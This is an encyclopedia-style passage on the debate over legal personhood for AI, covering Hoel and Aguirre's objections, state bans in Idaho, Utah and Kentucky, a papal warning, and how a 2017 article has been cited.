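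Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject both kinds of personhood. They argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind to support personhood, partly because advanced systems increasingly operate as swarms. They also oppose giving AI systems a status like a company's and want natural persons to stay in control. Swarms also worsen the problem of identity for a liability scheme, because if hundreds of short-lived agents jointly cause a loss, it is hard to say which of them should have had the money to cover it.

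Some American states have already banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, along with personhood for animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, and Utah adopted a similar ban in 2024. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel wants a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

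These bans are consistent with the 2017 conclusion. If an SAI can have only the rights that legislators define, legislators can also define none, as Idaho and Utah have done.

### Reception

The publisher's count of 72 citing works is a poor measure of the article's influence on the debate over legal personality, because some public-administration papers cite it only for general points about AI's risks and autonomy. Turner, who writes about legal personality, cites it in a note on using company law to give an autonomous system legal status. The note discusses work by Bayern and others, then lists the article under "See also" without discussing its argument.
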